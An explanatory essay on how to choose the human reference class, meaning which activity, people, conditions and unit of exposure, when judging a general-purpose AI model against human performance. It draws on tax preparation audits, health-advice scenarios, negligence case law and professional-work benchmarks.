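# Choosing the reference class when judging a general-purpose AI model against human performance

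## What a comparison with human performance consists of, and what it is for

Developers, regulators and users often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) model by comparing it with people. This requires a record of human performance, and the reference class is the set of cases that supplies it. A reference class specifies the activity, the people doing it, the conditions they work under and the period the record covers. The class is often obvious for a machine that does one job. But a general-purpose model does many, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering legal questions, so careful analysts can choose different classes for it and reach opposite verdicts.

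The claim "this model gives safer tax advice than people" leaves out too much to be true or false. Yet it matters to a growing number of taxpayers. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reported a survey in which 26% of US workers planned to use AI to help file their taxes, up from 11% the year before.

"Advice" covers at least two activities. Staff at the help centres of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, answer questions across a counter, while paid preparers fill in tax returns. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that Treasury inspectors tested the counter staff and received some wrong answers. A model may be good at avoiding wrong answers but poor at avoiding mistakes in a return, or the reverse.

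"People" is also vague. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), about 870,000 people were registered as preparers for 2025. Roughly two-thirds of them had no professional credential, and in most states anyone may do the work. On returns claiming refundable tax credits, these "unenrolled" preparers had higher error rates than credentialed preparers, trained volunteers and taxpayers who did their own returns, so a model could have a lower error rate than unenrolled preparers but a higher one than the other three groups.

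The conditions and period of the human work also have to be chosen. In tax preparation, a client may hand over complete paperwork or only mention some cash tips in passing. The overall error rates that GAO cited in February 2026 came from tax years 2006 to 2009, so using them means comparing a current model with work done more than fifteen years ago.

The remaining element is the unit of exposure, the unit in which one counts the activity. Shibu also mentions a Loyola University Chicago study in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time. Audits found errors on 60% of returns from paid preparers. These figures can't be compared, because the first counts answers to a single question and the second counts whole returns, each with dozens of entries that could be wrong.

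### The reference class problem

Behind any use of a human record lies an argument that logicians call the statistical syllogism:

- A proportion *p* of the cases in class F have attribute G.
- This case belongs to F.
- Therefore the probability that this case has G is *p*.

F is the reference class. The 60% figure comes from McTigue (2014), *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, testimony to the Senate on behalf of GAO. Put in this form, the argument is that 60% of returns by paid preparers contain an error and this return came from a paid preparer, so the probability that it contains an error is 60%. But suppose the preparer works in Oregon, which tests and licenses preparers. An earlier GAO analysis of returns for 2001 found that the odds of an accurate return were 72% higher there than for a comparable paid return elsewhere. Applied to a return with a 40% chance of being accurate, that would raise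 the chance to about 53%, even though only the reference class has changed.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. Any individual thing has indefinitely many attributes, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and inspecting it will not show which class to use. Venn advised preferring the more specific class as long as it still held enough cases. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named the problem and put the advice in its standard form, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

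The rule requires a trade-off between how much data a class provides and how closely its members resemble the individual case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate this with a life insurer estimating whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer insists that everyone in the class be identical to Alice, the class is empty. Each time it relaxes that requirement, it gains data, but the people in the class resemble Alice less, and there are many ways to relax it. When the classes nest inside one another, the choice is mostly about how far to relax the requirement, and actuaries have methods for deciding that.

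The rule does not settle the choice when classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten consumptives. A doctor advising a consumptive Englishman cannot use the rule to choose between these figures, because neither class is narrower than the other and nobody has figures for people who belong to both. The same problem arises in the tax case whenever one study covers unenrolled preparers, another covers returns with self-employment income, and the return in question falls under both.

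Followers of Reichenbach have generally held that no inference is possible in such a case. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* disputes this and argues that one can often draw a reasonable and informative conclusion even without data on the overlap. A puzzle that Roth and Tolbert discuss lends this reply some support, perhaps unintentionally. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid. The crowd includes ten former boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred, the only Canadian former scout, must have paid, because 9 paying scouts and 2 paying Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so one payer belongs to both groups. The puzzle is supposed to leave his case open, since the three classes give three different probabilities. Full counts can sometimes settle a case that percentages leave open, but published human error rates rarely come with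 counts that pin down the overlap in this way, so the practical difficulty remains.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects not only frequentists, who define probability as a proportion within a class, but also people who use other definitions of probability. Versions of it arise for those who take probability to be a ratio of equally possible cases, a degree of logical support, a physical tendency or a degree of belief. Some versions of these theories avoid the problem, but in Hájek's view they constrain probabilities so little that it becomes unclear why anyone should be guided by them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine: calling a patient's probability a degree of belief still leaves open which objective facts should shape the belief.

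Hájek proposes that probability is always the probability of one thing given another, so a probability stated without a condition is incomplete. This removes the puzzle of which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that it does not show which condition to use when making a decision. The proposal applies directly to comparisons with people. "The human error rate" is also incomplete, and becomes much less so when specified as "the error rate of unenrolled preparers on returns with tip income in 2014".

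Roth and Tolbert separate the problem for one individual, which they think data cannot solve, from the problem for many predictions at once. Suppose two forecasting models fit all the known classes equally well but disagree about a large share of cases. An analyst can collect the cases in which the first model forecasts a much higher risk than the second. The two average forecasts for that group differ, so the outcomes must contradict at least one of them, and the analyst can correct the model that was wrong and repeat the test. Two well-supported models therefore cannot go on disagreeing widely. This helps anyone judging a model over millions of tax returns but does little for a taxpayer with one. The test also assumes that everyone agrees on which outcome to forecast. It cannot settle whether the comparator (whoever or whatever the model is compared with) should be a counter clerk or an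 accountant.

### Events, exposure and rates

An event is the outcome one counts, such as a wrong refund. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could occur, and can be measured in tasks, hours, users or, for cars, miles. A rate is events divided by exposure. The relative rate is the model's rate divided by the comparator's, so a value below 1 favours the model. The Treasury inspectors, for instance, got a wrong answer about a college tuition credit on four of their visits, but calculating a rate from that count requires knowing how many times they asked about the credit.

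McTigue's testimony describes a test of human tax preparers that is small enough to use as a worked example. GAO investigators posed as taxpayers at 19 randomly selected offices of commercial preparers in one metropolitan area. Some played a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. Others played a mechanic with income on the side. Only 2 of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund, but 18 chose correctly between the standard deduction and itemised deductions. A hypothetical model prepares 100 returns of the same kind and gets 45 refunds and 10 deduction choices wrong.

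| Event | Preparers' rate per return | Invented model's rate per return | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 17/19 = 0.89 | 45/100 = 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Wrong choice of deduction | 1/19 = 0.05 | 10/100 = 0.10 | 1.9 |

The model is twice as good as the preparers or nearly twice as bad, on the same returns, depending on the event. (Nineteen visits are far too few to represent the trade, as GAO itself warned, and the second ratio rests on a single human mistake.)

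Scoring rules have a similar effect. If a refund within $100 of the correct figure counts as right, the preparers' score rises from 2 to 8 out of 19. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test of tax calculation built by the software firm Column Tax, allowing an error of $5 either way raised the number of returns the models got right by 15–20%. The same allowance would not have raised the score of GAO's preparers, because all their errors were larger than $5.

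The choice of exposure (here, returns or visits) matters just as much. Thomson Reuters' *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers* describes a more recent exercise in which testers for the Center for Taxpayer Rights, a non-profit group, made 53 visits to preparers. They obtained only 25 returns because the other preparers declined, typically when the tester had no Social Security card for a child. Any given number of wrong returns yields an error rate more than twice as high over 25 returns as over 53 visits. The choice therefore greatly affects how a preparer who turns away doubtful returns compares with a chatbot that attempts every one, and turning them away may well have been the right thing to do.

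The word "safer" also depends on whose harm is counted, and when. Of the 17 wrong refunds in GAO's visits, 16 were too large, by up to $3,718. The client leaves pleased but faces a possible audit later, and in the meantime the Treasury has paid out too much. An analyst who counts only harm to the client at the time of filing would find almost none.

### What the comparison is for

The purpose of a comparison settles much of what statistics leave open about the choice of reference class. People compare a model with human performance for at least three reasons, and in the tax case each reason calls for a different reference class.

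Someone deciding whether to use the model, or whether to allow it, wants to know what would happen without it. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes a taxpayer choosing between an inexpensive AI preparer and a costlier human professional. Some users face that choice, but others would have filled in the form themselves or gone to an uncredentialed preparer. At the $160 to $587 that GAO's investigators paid, some might have gone without help. The right reference class is the mix of alternatives that the model's actual users would otherwise have chosen. If seven in ten would have prepared their own return and three in ten would have paid someone, the audit figures of 50% for self-prepared returns and 60% for paid ones imply errors on 53% of returns. This estimate is rough because paid preparers see harder returns, some of the errors on those returns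 begin with what the client told them, and taxpayers who turn to a chatbot may differ from both groups.

A regulator or a court asks instead whether the model's conduct meets an acceptable standard. The reference class for that question is practitioners who meet the duties of their profession, rather than average practitioners, because a wrong tax return is not acceptable even if most returns in the trade are wrong. US law penalises preparers who understate a client's tax by taking "unreasonable positions", and anyone preparing a claim for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, has to ask further questions when the client's information seems wrong or incomplete. Credentialed practitioners must also follow Treasury rules that do not generally bind other preparers.

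The accuracy of a tax return does not always show how well the preparer did the work. In 2008 auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) paid for 28 returns. TIGTA's *Most Tax Returns Prepared by a Limited Sample of Unenrolled Preparers* records 17 wrong returns (61%) and treats six of those (21% of all the returns) as wilful or reckless. In GAO's visits, all 19 preparers correctly left out a credit for child-care expenses, but many gave a mistaken reason for doing so. Two preparers showed the mechanic what the refund would be with and without the side income, and then left the income out. A count of wrong refunds would not distinguish that omission from an arithmetic error. An AI model that got 45% of returns wrong would improve on the 53% above, but it could still fall short of the professional standard if its errors arose because it never asked where the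 child lived.

The third purpose is to find out how capable the model is. For this, people and the model should face the same problems, with the same information and marking. *SteuerLLM* (2026) takes this approach with questions from real German university tax-law examinations, which allows a comparison with students' actual results. Students sitting an examination are a sensible reference class for measuring legal reasoning, but an odd one for predicting what happens to a waitress's refund. *TaxCalcBench* is narrower still, because it gives the model all the information that the return requires and tests only the calculation. Leading models of mid-2025 got fewer than a third of its 51 returns right. That result is now dated, and the test's design matters more. In GAO's visits, the most common serious failure, in 12 of the 19, was to leave out income that did not appear on the employer's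 form. A test that supplies every figure in advance cannot detect that failure in a person or a machine, so a high score would show that a model can calculate but not that taxpayers are better off using it.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to place

Venn remarked that a name gives some guidance in choosing a reference class. If a man is called a miner, the insurer knows which table to use. The name of a single-purpose device gives similar guidance. Tax software takes in figures and produces a return, its maker states what it is for, and the return is a natural unit of exposure. Analysts know to compare the software with human tax preparers, though they may disagree about which ones.

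A general-purpose model has no such label. One conversation may start with a question about selling a house, move on to unreported tips and end with a draft letter to the IRS. A counter clerk, a preparer and an attorney might each have handled part of it, under different rules and with different error rates, but no single job covers it all. There is also no agreed unit, since one could count messages, conversations, returns or users, and an error rate that looks low per message may look high per return. The user also sets the conditions, by uploading every document or typing one vague sentence. The developer may never learn whether the user acted on the answer.

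Comparison is still possible, but the analyst has to make each choice openly and in a workable order. The activity comes first, because it determines which people are relevant. The people and their working conditions come next. A class that matches on all of these may hold too few cases to give a stable rate, so the analyst then has to decide whether to pool it with a larger one. Even a large class may have a mix of easy and hard tasks that differs from the model's, which calls for the kind of adjustment epidemiologists make. After these steps, the analyst can reasonably move from single tasks to the effects of a whole deployment. The last choice is how to handle change over time. People increasingly do this work with AI, and where AI systems come to do much of it themselves, the analyst must decide whether to include their record in the reference class.

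## Defining the comparable activity for a system that does many things

The comparable activity is the human activity that an analyst treats as equivalent to what the model is doing. For a general-purpose model, the analyst needs a list of these, and the wording of an entry can decide whether an output counts as an error. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) on professional tax work, includes an example. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly replied that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of gain. It did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. The reply is correct as an answer to Anna's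 question but incomplete as advice to a client selling a home.

### Sorting use into activities

An analyst can sort a record of use into activities by function, stakes, user and setting. Function is what the output is for, such as understanding a rule or replying to a tax notice. Stakes are how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. The user matters because an accountant can spot mistakes that a waitress may not. The setting includes anything that comes between the output and its effect, such as a supervisor who reads every letter before it goes out. A draft letter to the IRS can therefore belong to two activities. The comparable human work is a junior colleague's draft if a tax preparer will check the letter, but a professional's finished letter if a taxpayer will mail it that evening.

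Each split leaves fewer cases per category, so a workable rule is to split a category only when doing so would change the comparator or the harm an error would do. For example, tax questions in English and Spanish can stay together unless different people would answer them if the model didn't. The analyst should also fix the list of categories before looking at any error rates, because anyone who sorts the cases afterwards can usually find a grouping that makes the model look better than it is.

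Neither the user's job nor the type of output reliably identifies the comparable activity. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) found that managers made up 23% of the people it surveyed, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for things other than managing. The type of output can also group different activities together. The "plan or strategy" category covers both a company's content strategy and a workout schedule, and 44% of the conversations that produced this type of output were for work, while 49% were personal.

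### Choosing the unit

After choosing the activities to compare, the analyst has to decide what counts as one instance of each. Options include an answer, a conversation, a finished piece of work, an hour and a user-year (one person's use over a year). This choice can reverse the conclusion about whether the model outperforms people, even when nobody disputes the facts.

Suppose a tax firm's staff spend 1,000 hours a year writing 200 memos for 100 clients, and 10 of the memos contain a serious error. The firm then switches to a model. Memos are now cheap, so the same clients ask for 2,000 a year. The model takes 500 hours to write them, and 60 contain a serious error.

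| Unit | Staff's rate | Model's rate | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 10/200 = 0.05 | 60/2,000 = 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Hour | 10/1,000 = 0.01 | 60/500 = 0.12 | 12 |
| Client-year | 10/100 = 0.10 | 60/100 = 0.60 | 6 |

Per memo, the model is clearly better than the staff. Per hour it looks twelve times worse, but most of that gap comes from its speed. This distortion can be very large in practice. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work built by OpenAI, estimated that GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than human experts. If both had made the same number of errors per task, GPT-5 would have made about 90 times as many per hour.

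An agent's hour also differs from an employee's, since one employee can run several agents at once. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Hours are a sensible unit when the exposure is time, as in watching a patient overnight.

The client-year figure instead measures how many errors a client encounters in a year, which has indeed increased. However, the clients also have 1,800 more memos, some of which will have replaced guesswork. Weighing the additional errors against the benefits of the additional memos requires a deployment-level comparison, which counts all outcomes with and without the model.

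Error rates per answer or message are hard to compare across products because the number of messages depends on the product. Anthropic found that a typical chat conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds, while a typical session in Claude Code, its tool for delegating work to an agent, contains a single human prompt. If one post in ten from each product included a false claim, the error rate would be 10% per prompt in Claude Code and about 0.8% per round in chat.

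Tokens, the small pieces of text in which developers measure usage, are also a poor unit of comparison. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little. Its industry rankings also change with the measure. Manufacturing firms rank first for intensity of ChatGPT use but last for intensity of use through OpenAI's Codex agent and the company's programming interface.

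The finished piece of work is usually the best default, because that is what someone relies on. When someone asks a question, the finished piece is the whole exchange up to the point where they act, so Anna's case would count as one piece of advice with one omission. But pieces of work vary greatly in size. The 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI released would take a professional from half an hour to 100 hours, so a single error rate for all of them is a poor guide to the error rate on the shortest or longest tasks.

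### Where the list of activities comes from

Analysts have three main sources for the list: catalogues of occupations, work samples written by experts, and logs of real use.

The best-known catalogue is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. It lists the tasks that make up each occupation and rates their relevance, importance and frequency, largely from surveys of people in the job. Its categories link easily to wage and employment data, which helps an analyst find the people to compare a model with. But O\*NET does not record how well workers do these tasks, so it cannot supply an error rate. It also covers only occupations, and no occupational list includes a taxpayer doing their own return or a parent asking about a fever. About 35% of the conversations that Anthropic sampled on weekdays were personal, and just under 50% at weekends.

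GDPval builds on O\*NET. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and picked 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in their sector. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by their O\*NET ratings, could be done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. For the 220 released tasks, other experts compared the model's work with the professional's without being told which was which.

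Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Since then, OpenAI's announcements have put less emphasis on the human comparison. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives results on a variant called GDPval-AA as Elo ratings, which rank competitors by their results against each other. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748. These ratings show which model is ahead, but not how often either would outperform a human professional such as an accountant. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval.

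The test has gaps that matter when comparing safety. It excludes manual work and tasks that need proprietary software, personal data or communication between people. Like *TaxCalcBench*, it supplies the necessary information in advance. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

A win rate also gives every loss the same weight. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade the severity of GPT-5's losses, and about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up no more than about 2% of all its work. Nobody graded the professionals' work in the same way, so there is no human rate for comparison. A model could win 85% of comparisons and still cause more serious harm than the professionals.

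Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a rival test, call it a mistake to build a benchmark from shares of GDP or the O\*NET categories, because they expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields where the strongest models pay for themselves. GDPx covers 11 such fields, including chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on it in early November 2026. That score is not on the same scale as GDPval's 84.9%, but the two give very different impressions of what models can do. Kan and colleagues have a good case if the aim is to track the strongest models, but their list is much less suitable for judging how a model compares with people in ordinary use, which it largely leaves out.

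Evaluators can list a model's activities from usage logs, which record what people ask it to do. For the Economic Index, Anthropic now samples conversations continuously instead of from a single week, as in earlier editions, and an automated classifier labels each conversation by its main output. In the June edition, explanations made up 17% of chat and agent conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May, so the sampling dates can change the list.

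Logs cover only one company's customers, who are unusual because computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US employment. Logs also end when the conversation does, so they rarely show what happened next. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) described five measures that it obtains by asking Claude about anonymised transcripts. They cover skills, complexity, autonomy, success and purpose, but not the harm a mistake could do. Claude's assessment of success from a transcript is also weak evidence that, for example, a tax return was correct.

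The three sources work best together. The list of activities should come from logs, because only logs include the half of use that is personal. O\*NET can then help identify the people who do the same work for a living, and expert-written samples can measure how well the model and those people do it. How much weight to give each activity is a separate problem, for which epidemiologists have standard methods.

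### A health question

Health advice is harder to match to a comparable human activity than office work because the user could have sent the same message to very different people, or to nobody. Sorting messages by function removes some of the difficulty. "Can I take these two pills together?" is a question for a pharmacist, and "What does this diagnosis mean?" is a request for an explanation that a doctor may already have tried to give. "I have had this pain since yesterday. Should I see someone?" is harder to classify because a doctor, a telephone nurse line or a web search could each deal with it, and many people would just wait.

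Suppose that 1,000 people send such a message and 50 of them need urgent care. The chatbot fails to tell 8 of those 50 to get help. These figures are invented, but their order of magnitude is plausible.

| Comparator | Urgent cases missed, out of 50 | Chatbot's relative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2 | 4.0 |
| Nurse line | 5 | 1.6 |
| Web search | 15 | 0.53 |
| No advice | 25 | 0.32 |

The chatbot is four times as dangerous as a doctor and about a third as dangerous as no advice. As in the tax case, a decision about whether to offer it turns on what these users would otherwise have done. If 10% would have seen a doctor, 20% would have called the nurse line, 40% would have searched the web and 30% would have done nothing, then about 15 urgent cases would have gone unrecognised without the chatbot, and its relative rate is 0.54. (This assumes that urgent cases are equally common in all four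 groups. In reality, people who feel very ill are probably more likely to call a doctor.)

Although users benefit on average, those who would have seen a doctor are worse off, and their number could grow as the chatbot becomes more convenient. If every user's alternative were either a doctor or nothing, the chatbot would do more harm than good if more than about 74% of them would have seen a doctor.

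Unnecessary visits have to count as well as missed cases, because a chatbot that sent all 1,000 people to an emergency department would miss nobody.

The setting narrows the choice of comparison somewhat. Anthropic found that medical questions make up a larger share of use outside the working week, when most doctors' offices are closed. At two in the morning, the realistic alternatives are a nurse line, a search engine or waiting. Benchmark scores do not help with this choice. OpenAI reports a score of 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional and lists scores for other models, but none for a doctor or a nurse.

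### How negligence law chooses the activity

A court judging the chatbot's advice would ask what standard of care applied. Judges have long faced this question with people who take on work beyond their experience. English courts usually set the standard by the activity, without making allowances for the person doing it.

The leading case is *Nettleship v Weston* (Court of Appeal, 1971). A learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. The court held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, even though the instructor knew she was neither. Lord Justice Megaw reasoned that if the standard varied with each driver's experience, courts would have no stable way to decide how much experience should count, and this reasoning applies equally well to reference classes.

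*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986) extended the idea to specialist work. A junior doctor in a special care baby unit put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. As a result the monitor gave misleading readings, and the baby received too much oxygen. Lord Justice Mustill tied the standard to the post that the doctor filled in that unit, and refused to lower it for inexperience. One judge disagreed, on the ground that doctors have to learn by doing the job. The junior doctor nevertheless escaped blame, because he had asked a more senior colleague to check his work. The senior doctor missed the error and was found negligent. (The House of Lords later ordered a retrial, but only on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.)

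On this reasoning, a general-purpose model that advises on a newborn's medication would have to meet the standard of someone competent to give that advice. Its developer could not defend it by arguing that it is a generalist or excels at other tasks. *Wilsher* also suggests that a model can meet the standard by referring the user to a doctor when a question is beyond its competence, so an analyst should count a timely referral as a success rather than a failure to answer.

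The rule still leaves the activity open to dispute. In *Phillips v William Whiteley* (1938), a woman developed an abscess after a jeweller pierced her ears. The judge asked whether the jeweller had been as careful as a reasonable jeweller, and did not require the hygiene of a surgeon. A chatbot's developer would presumably compare its product to the jeweller, arguing that it provides general information and that nobody should mistake it for a clinic. An injured user would cite *Wilsher*. Much would depend on how the company had presented the product and what users could reasonably expect from it. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes judging an algorithm against others engaged in the "same type of conduct", which also requires deciding how to describe the conduct.

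### Whether an algorithm can be reasonable

These cases concern people, and their reasoning may not carry over to software. Courts have traditionally treated algorithms as tools, so different rules govern the harm they cause. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, Chagal-Feferkorn (2021) concluded that the test of reasonableness generally fits self-learning systems. Her earlier article, *The Reasonable Algorithm*, gives the main argument in favour. A patient may receive the same wrong diagnosis from a physician or a medical algorithm. If the physician is judged on the care taken and the algorithm under rules written for tools, similar injuries can lead to different results for no good reason. Chagal-Feferkorn therefore proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard, modelled on the reasonable professional.

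The 2021 article adapts the human test to account for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions. Its standard is meant to promote safety and compensate victims without discouraging useful technology. This is sensible, but it brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to decide which differences count. An algorithm that never tires should perhaps face a stricter standard than a doctor at the end of a night shift, while one that cannot examine the patient might deserve some allowance. Each adjustment moves the comparison further from any group of people whose performance has actually been recorded.

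The objection that an algorithm cannot be careful or careless because it has no mind is weaker in negligence law, where a defendant's actual mental abilities do not matter. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) supplies much of this argument, although its main aim is to give AI researchers a target. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack that his neighbour had warned him was a fire hazard, and it burned down the neighbour's property. He argued that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee the danger, but the court rejected this because the test was what a reasonable person would have known. Criminal law, by contrast, often depends on intent, and Rane acknowledges that it is unclear what intent would mean for a model.

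Rane also argues that researchers pay too much attention to the number of mistakes and too little to their type, such as whether a person could have understood the mistake and limited the damage. The reasonable person is also not the average person, since average drivers sometimes text at the wheel. A model with a relative rate below 1 may therefore still behave unreasonably, because its errors, though fewer, may be of a kind that no competent person would make.

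Some of Rane's material counts against the proposal, at least for anyone who wants a number. In *McCullough v State* (1983), a trial judge explained "reasonable doubt" to a jury as about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the concept is inherently qualitative. Rane also points out that ideas of what is reasonable vary by place and over time. A system built in the United States to spot poachers from the air could easily mistake an African farmer protecting livestock for a poacher. Reasonableness is useful for choosing the activity and identifying unacceptable errors, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

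### Activities with no human counterpart

Some uses of AI have no obvious human match. Rane's examples are playing Go and predicting how proteins fold, where systems succeeded because they found solutions that people would not ordinarily produce. Rane would not require reasonable behaviour from these systems as long as they stay within those uses. An analyst can still compare their results with people's, because only the methods are new. People have played Go for centuries, and biologists worked out protein structures in the laboratory long before AI could predict them.

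A model might read every message sent inside a large company to look for fraud. No company ever employed enough people to do that, so the human rate of false accusations from such reading is zero divided by zero, and the model's rate cannot be calculated relative to it. This is a reason to use an absolute limit, a fixed maximum for how often a harm may occur, whatever people do. Regulators' guidance for large aeroplanes sets such a limit, requiring that any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems be expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

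But absolute limits usually depend on an implicit reference class. According to the same guidance, there had historically been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators divided that share among an assumed hundred possible failures, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each failure. The limit is therefore based on the record of earlier aircraft with human crews. Limits also need a unit. Even a limit of one serious error per million answers would permit 2,000 serious errors a year if a million users each asked 2,000 questions annually.

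Evaluators can also often split a new activity into parts that people perform. For example, fraud investigators read messages that someone has flagged, and their false accusations can be counted per message investigated. Evaluators can also compare total fraud losses with and without the system, even though nobody read the unflagged messages before.

The reply is weaker for harms that arise from scale. A doctor who is wrong about a drug misleads one practice's patients, but a model with the same error could mislead millions of people on the same day. Doctors' errors are largely independent, so adding up their individual records would not show how likely that is. An absolute limit is the better tool for this risk, such as a cap on how many people a single flaw can reach before someone has to detect it and stop the system.

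## Choosing which people, and under what conditions they work

After choosing the activity, an analyst has to choose whose performance to compare with the model's. For a model that drafts contracts, the comparator could be an average adult, a typical contracts lawyer, a leading specialist, the best drafter anyone can find, or a firm in which several people check each document. The performance gaps between these comparators may be wider than the gap between the model and any one of them.

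Each comparison group suits a different purpose. The average adult is useful for general claims about how capable a model is, and for estimating how much it adds to what an ordinary person could do alone. An employer who wants to predict what will happen if a model takes over some of the drafting needs to know how well typical workers do it. Experts are a better comparison when nobody will check the output, or when the ability itself is dangerous. A developer testing for knowledge of biological weapons learns little from finding that a model outscores people who never studied biology. The best performer is useful for judging whether a model can do something that no person can. A team suits work that organisations divide among several people, such as diagnosing a rare cancer.

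Developers do not always state which people they compared a model with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that some reports describe a model as "above human average" without clearly defining the humans' expertise.

Even within one occupation, an average can mislead. Suppose nine of ten tax preparers make a serious error on 2% of returns and the tenth does so on 32%. If all ten handle the same number of returns, their average rate is 5%. A model with a rate of 4% beats the group average but does worse than nine of the ten preparers. The average can be used to calculate how many errors would disappear if every client switched to the model, but most clients would then have a higher risk of a serious error.

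### One person or a different specialist for each task

Nobody is good at everything a general-purpose model does. An analyst can compare the model with one person across all the tasks or with a different specialist on each. Some hypothetical error rates show how much the two results can differ.

| Errors per 100 answers | Tax | Medicines | Contracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 4 | 40 | 30 | 24.7 |
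| Pharmacist | 35 | 3 | 40 | 26.0 |
| Lawyer | 20 | 45 | 5 | 23.3 |
| Specialist in each field | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Model | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7.7 |

The model makes about a third as many errors as the lawyer (a relative rate of 0.33), who has the lowest average error rate of the three individuals. It makes nearly twice as many errors as the three specialists (a relative rate of 1.9), who each stay within their own field.

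The one-person comparison supports a claim about breadth, but it is a poor guide to whether someone should use the model. A pharmacist would not normally answer a question about a contract, so few clients would receive the advice behind the 40 errors in that cell. The main exception is people who would otherwise handle every task themselves.

The comparison with specialists has the opposite fault, because it assumes that every question reaches the right professional at once. If 10% of questions go to the wrong specialist, who errs on 35% of them (the average of the off-field rates in the table), the specialists' combined error rate rises from 4% to 7.1%, close to the model's. A fair comparison has to include the referrals and, for many users, the cost and delay of seeing three people.

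### Measuring against the whole world

Both comparisons depend on who took the test, and researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to find, such as graduate students or online workers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the entire world population as the reference class.

Their scale starts from *p*, the share of the world's people who would answer a question correctly under exam conditions. The question's difficulty level is

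L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p)

where *B* is the base of the logarithm. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in 10 could answer is at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Percentiles bunch together at the top, where 99% and 99.9% look almost the same, but on this scale they are a full level apart. The scale can also place a model above most people and still below the rarest human ability.

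The method needs questions with a known human success rate. Romero and colleagues took text-only questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a public set of cognitive tests called ICAR. A language model used an existing set of rubrics to rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention and knowledge.

None of these tests sampled the whole world, so a language model estimated how everyone else would have done. Its prompt contained the question and correct answer, a description of the people who took the test, their success rate, and a description of the world population. The model was told to allow for differences in age, schooling, health and language, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

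The rubrics were designed for a base of 10 for every kind of demand, but the estimated base was about 32 for volume (how much material a task involves), 17 for attention and 5.1 for knowledge. Moving up two levels therefore divides the share of people who succeed by about 26 for knowledge but by about 1,000 for volume, so a model at level 4 on both scales would not be equally exceptional on both. For comprehension, the base was close to 1, so questions rated as harder were only slightly harder for people. For social reasoning, questions rated as harder came out as easier, probably because there were too few of them for a good estimate.

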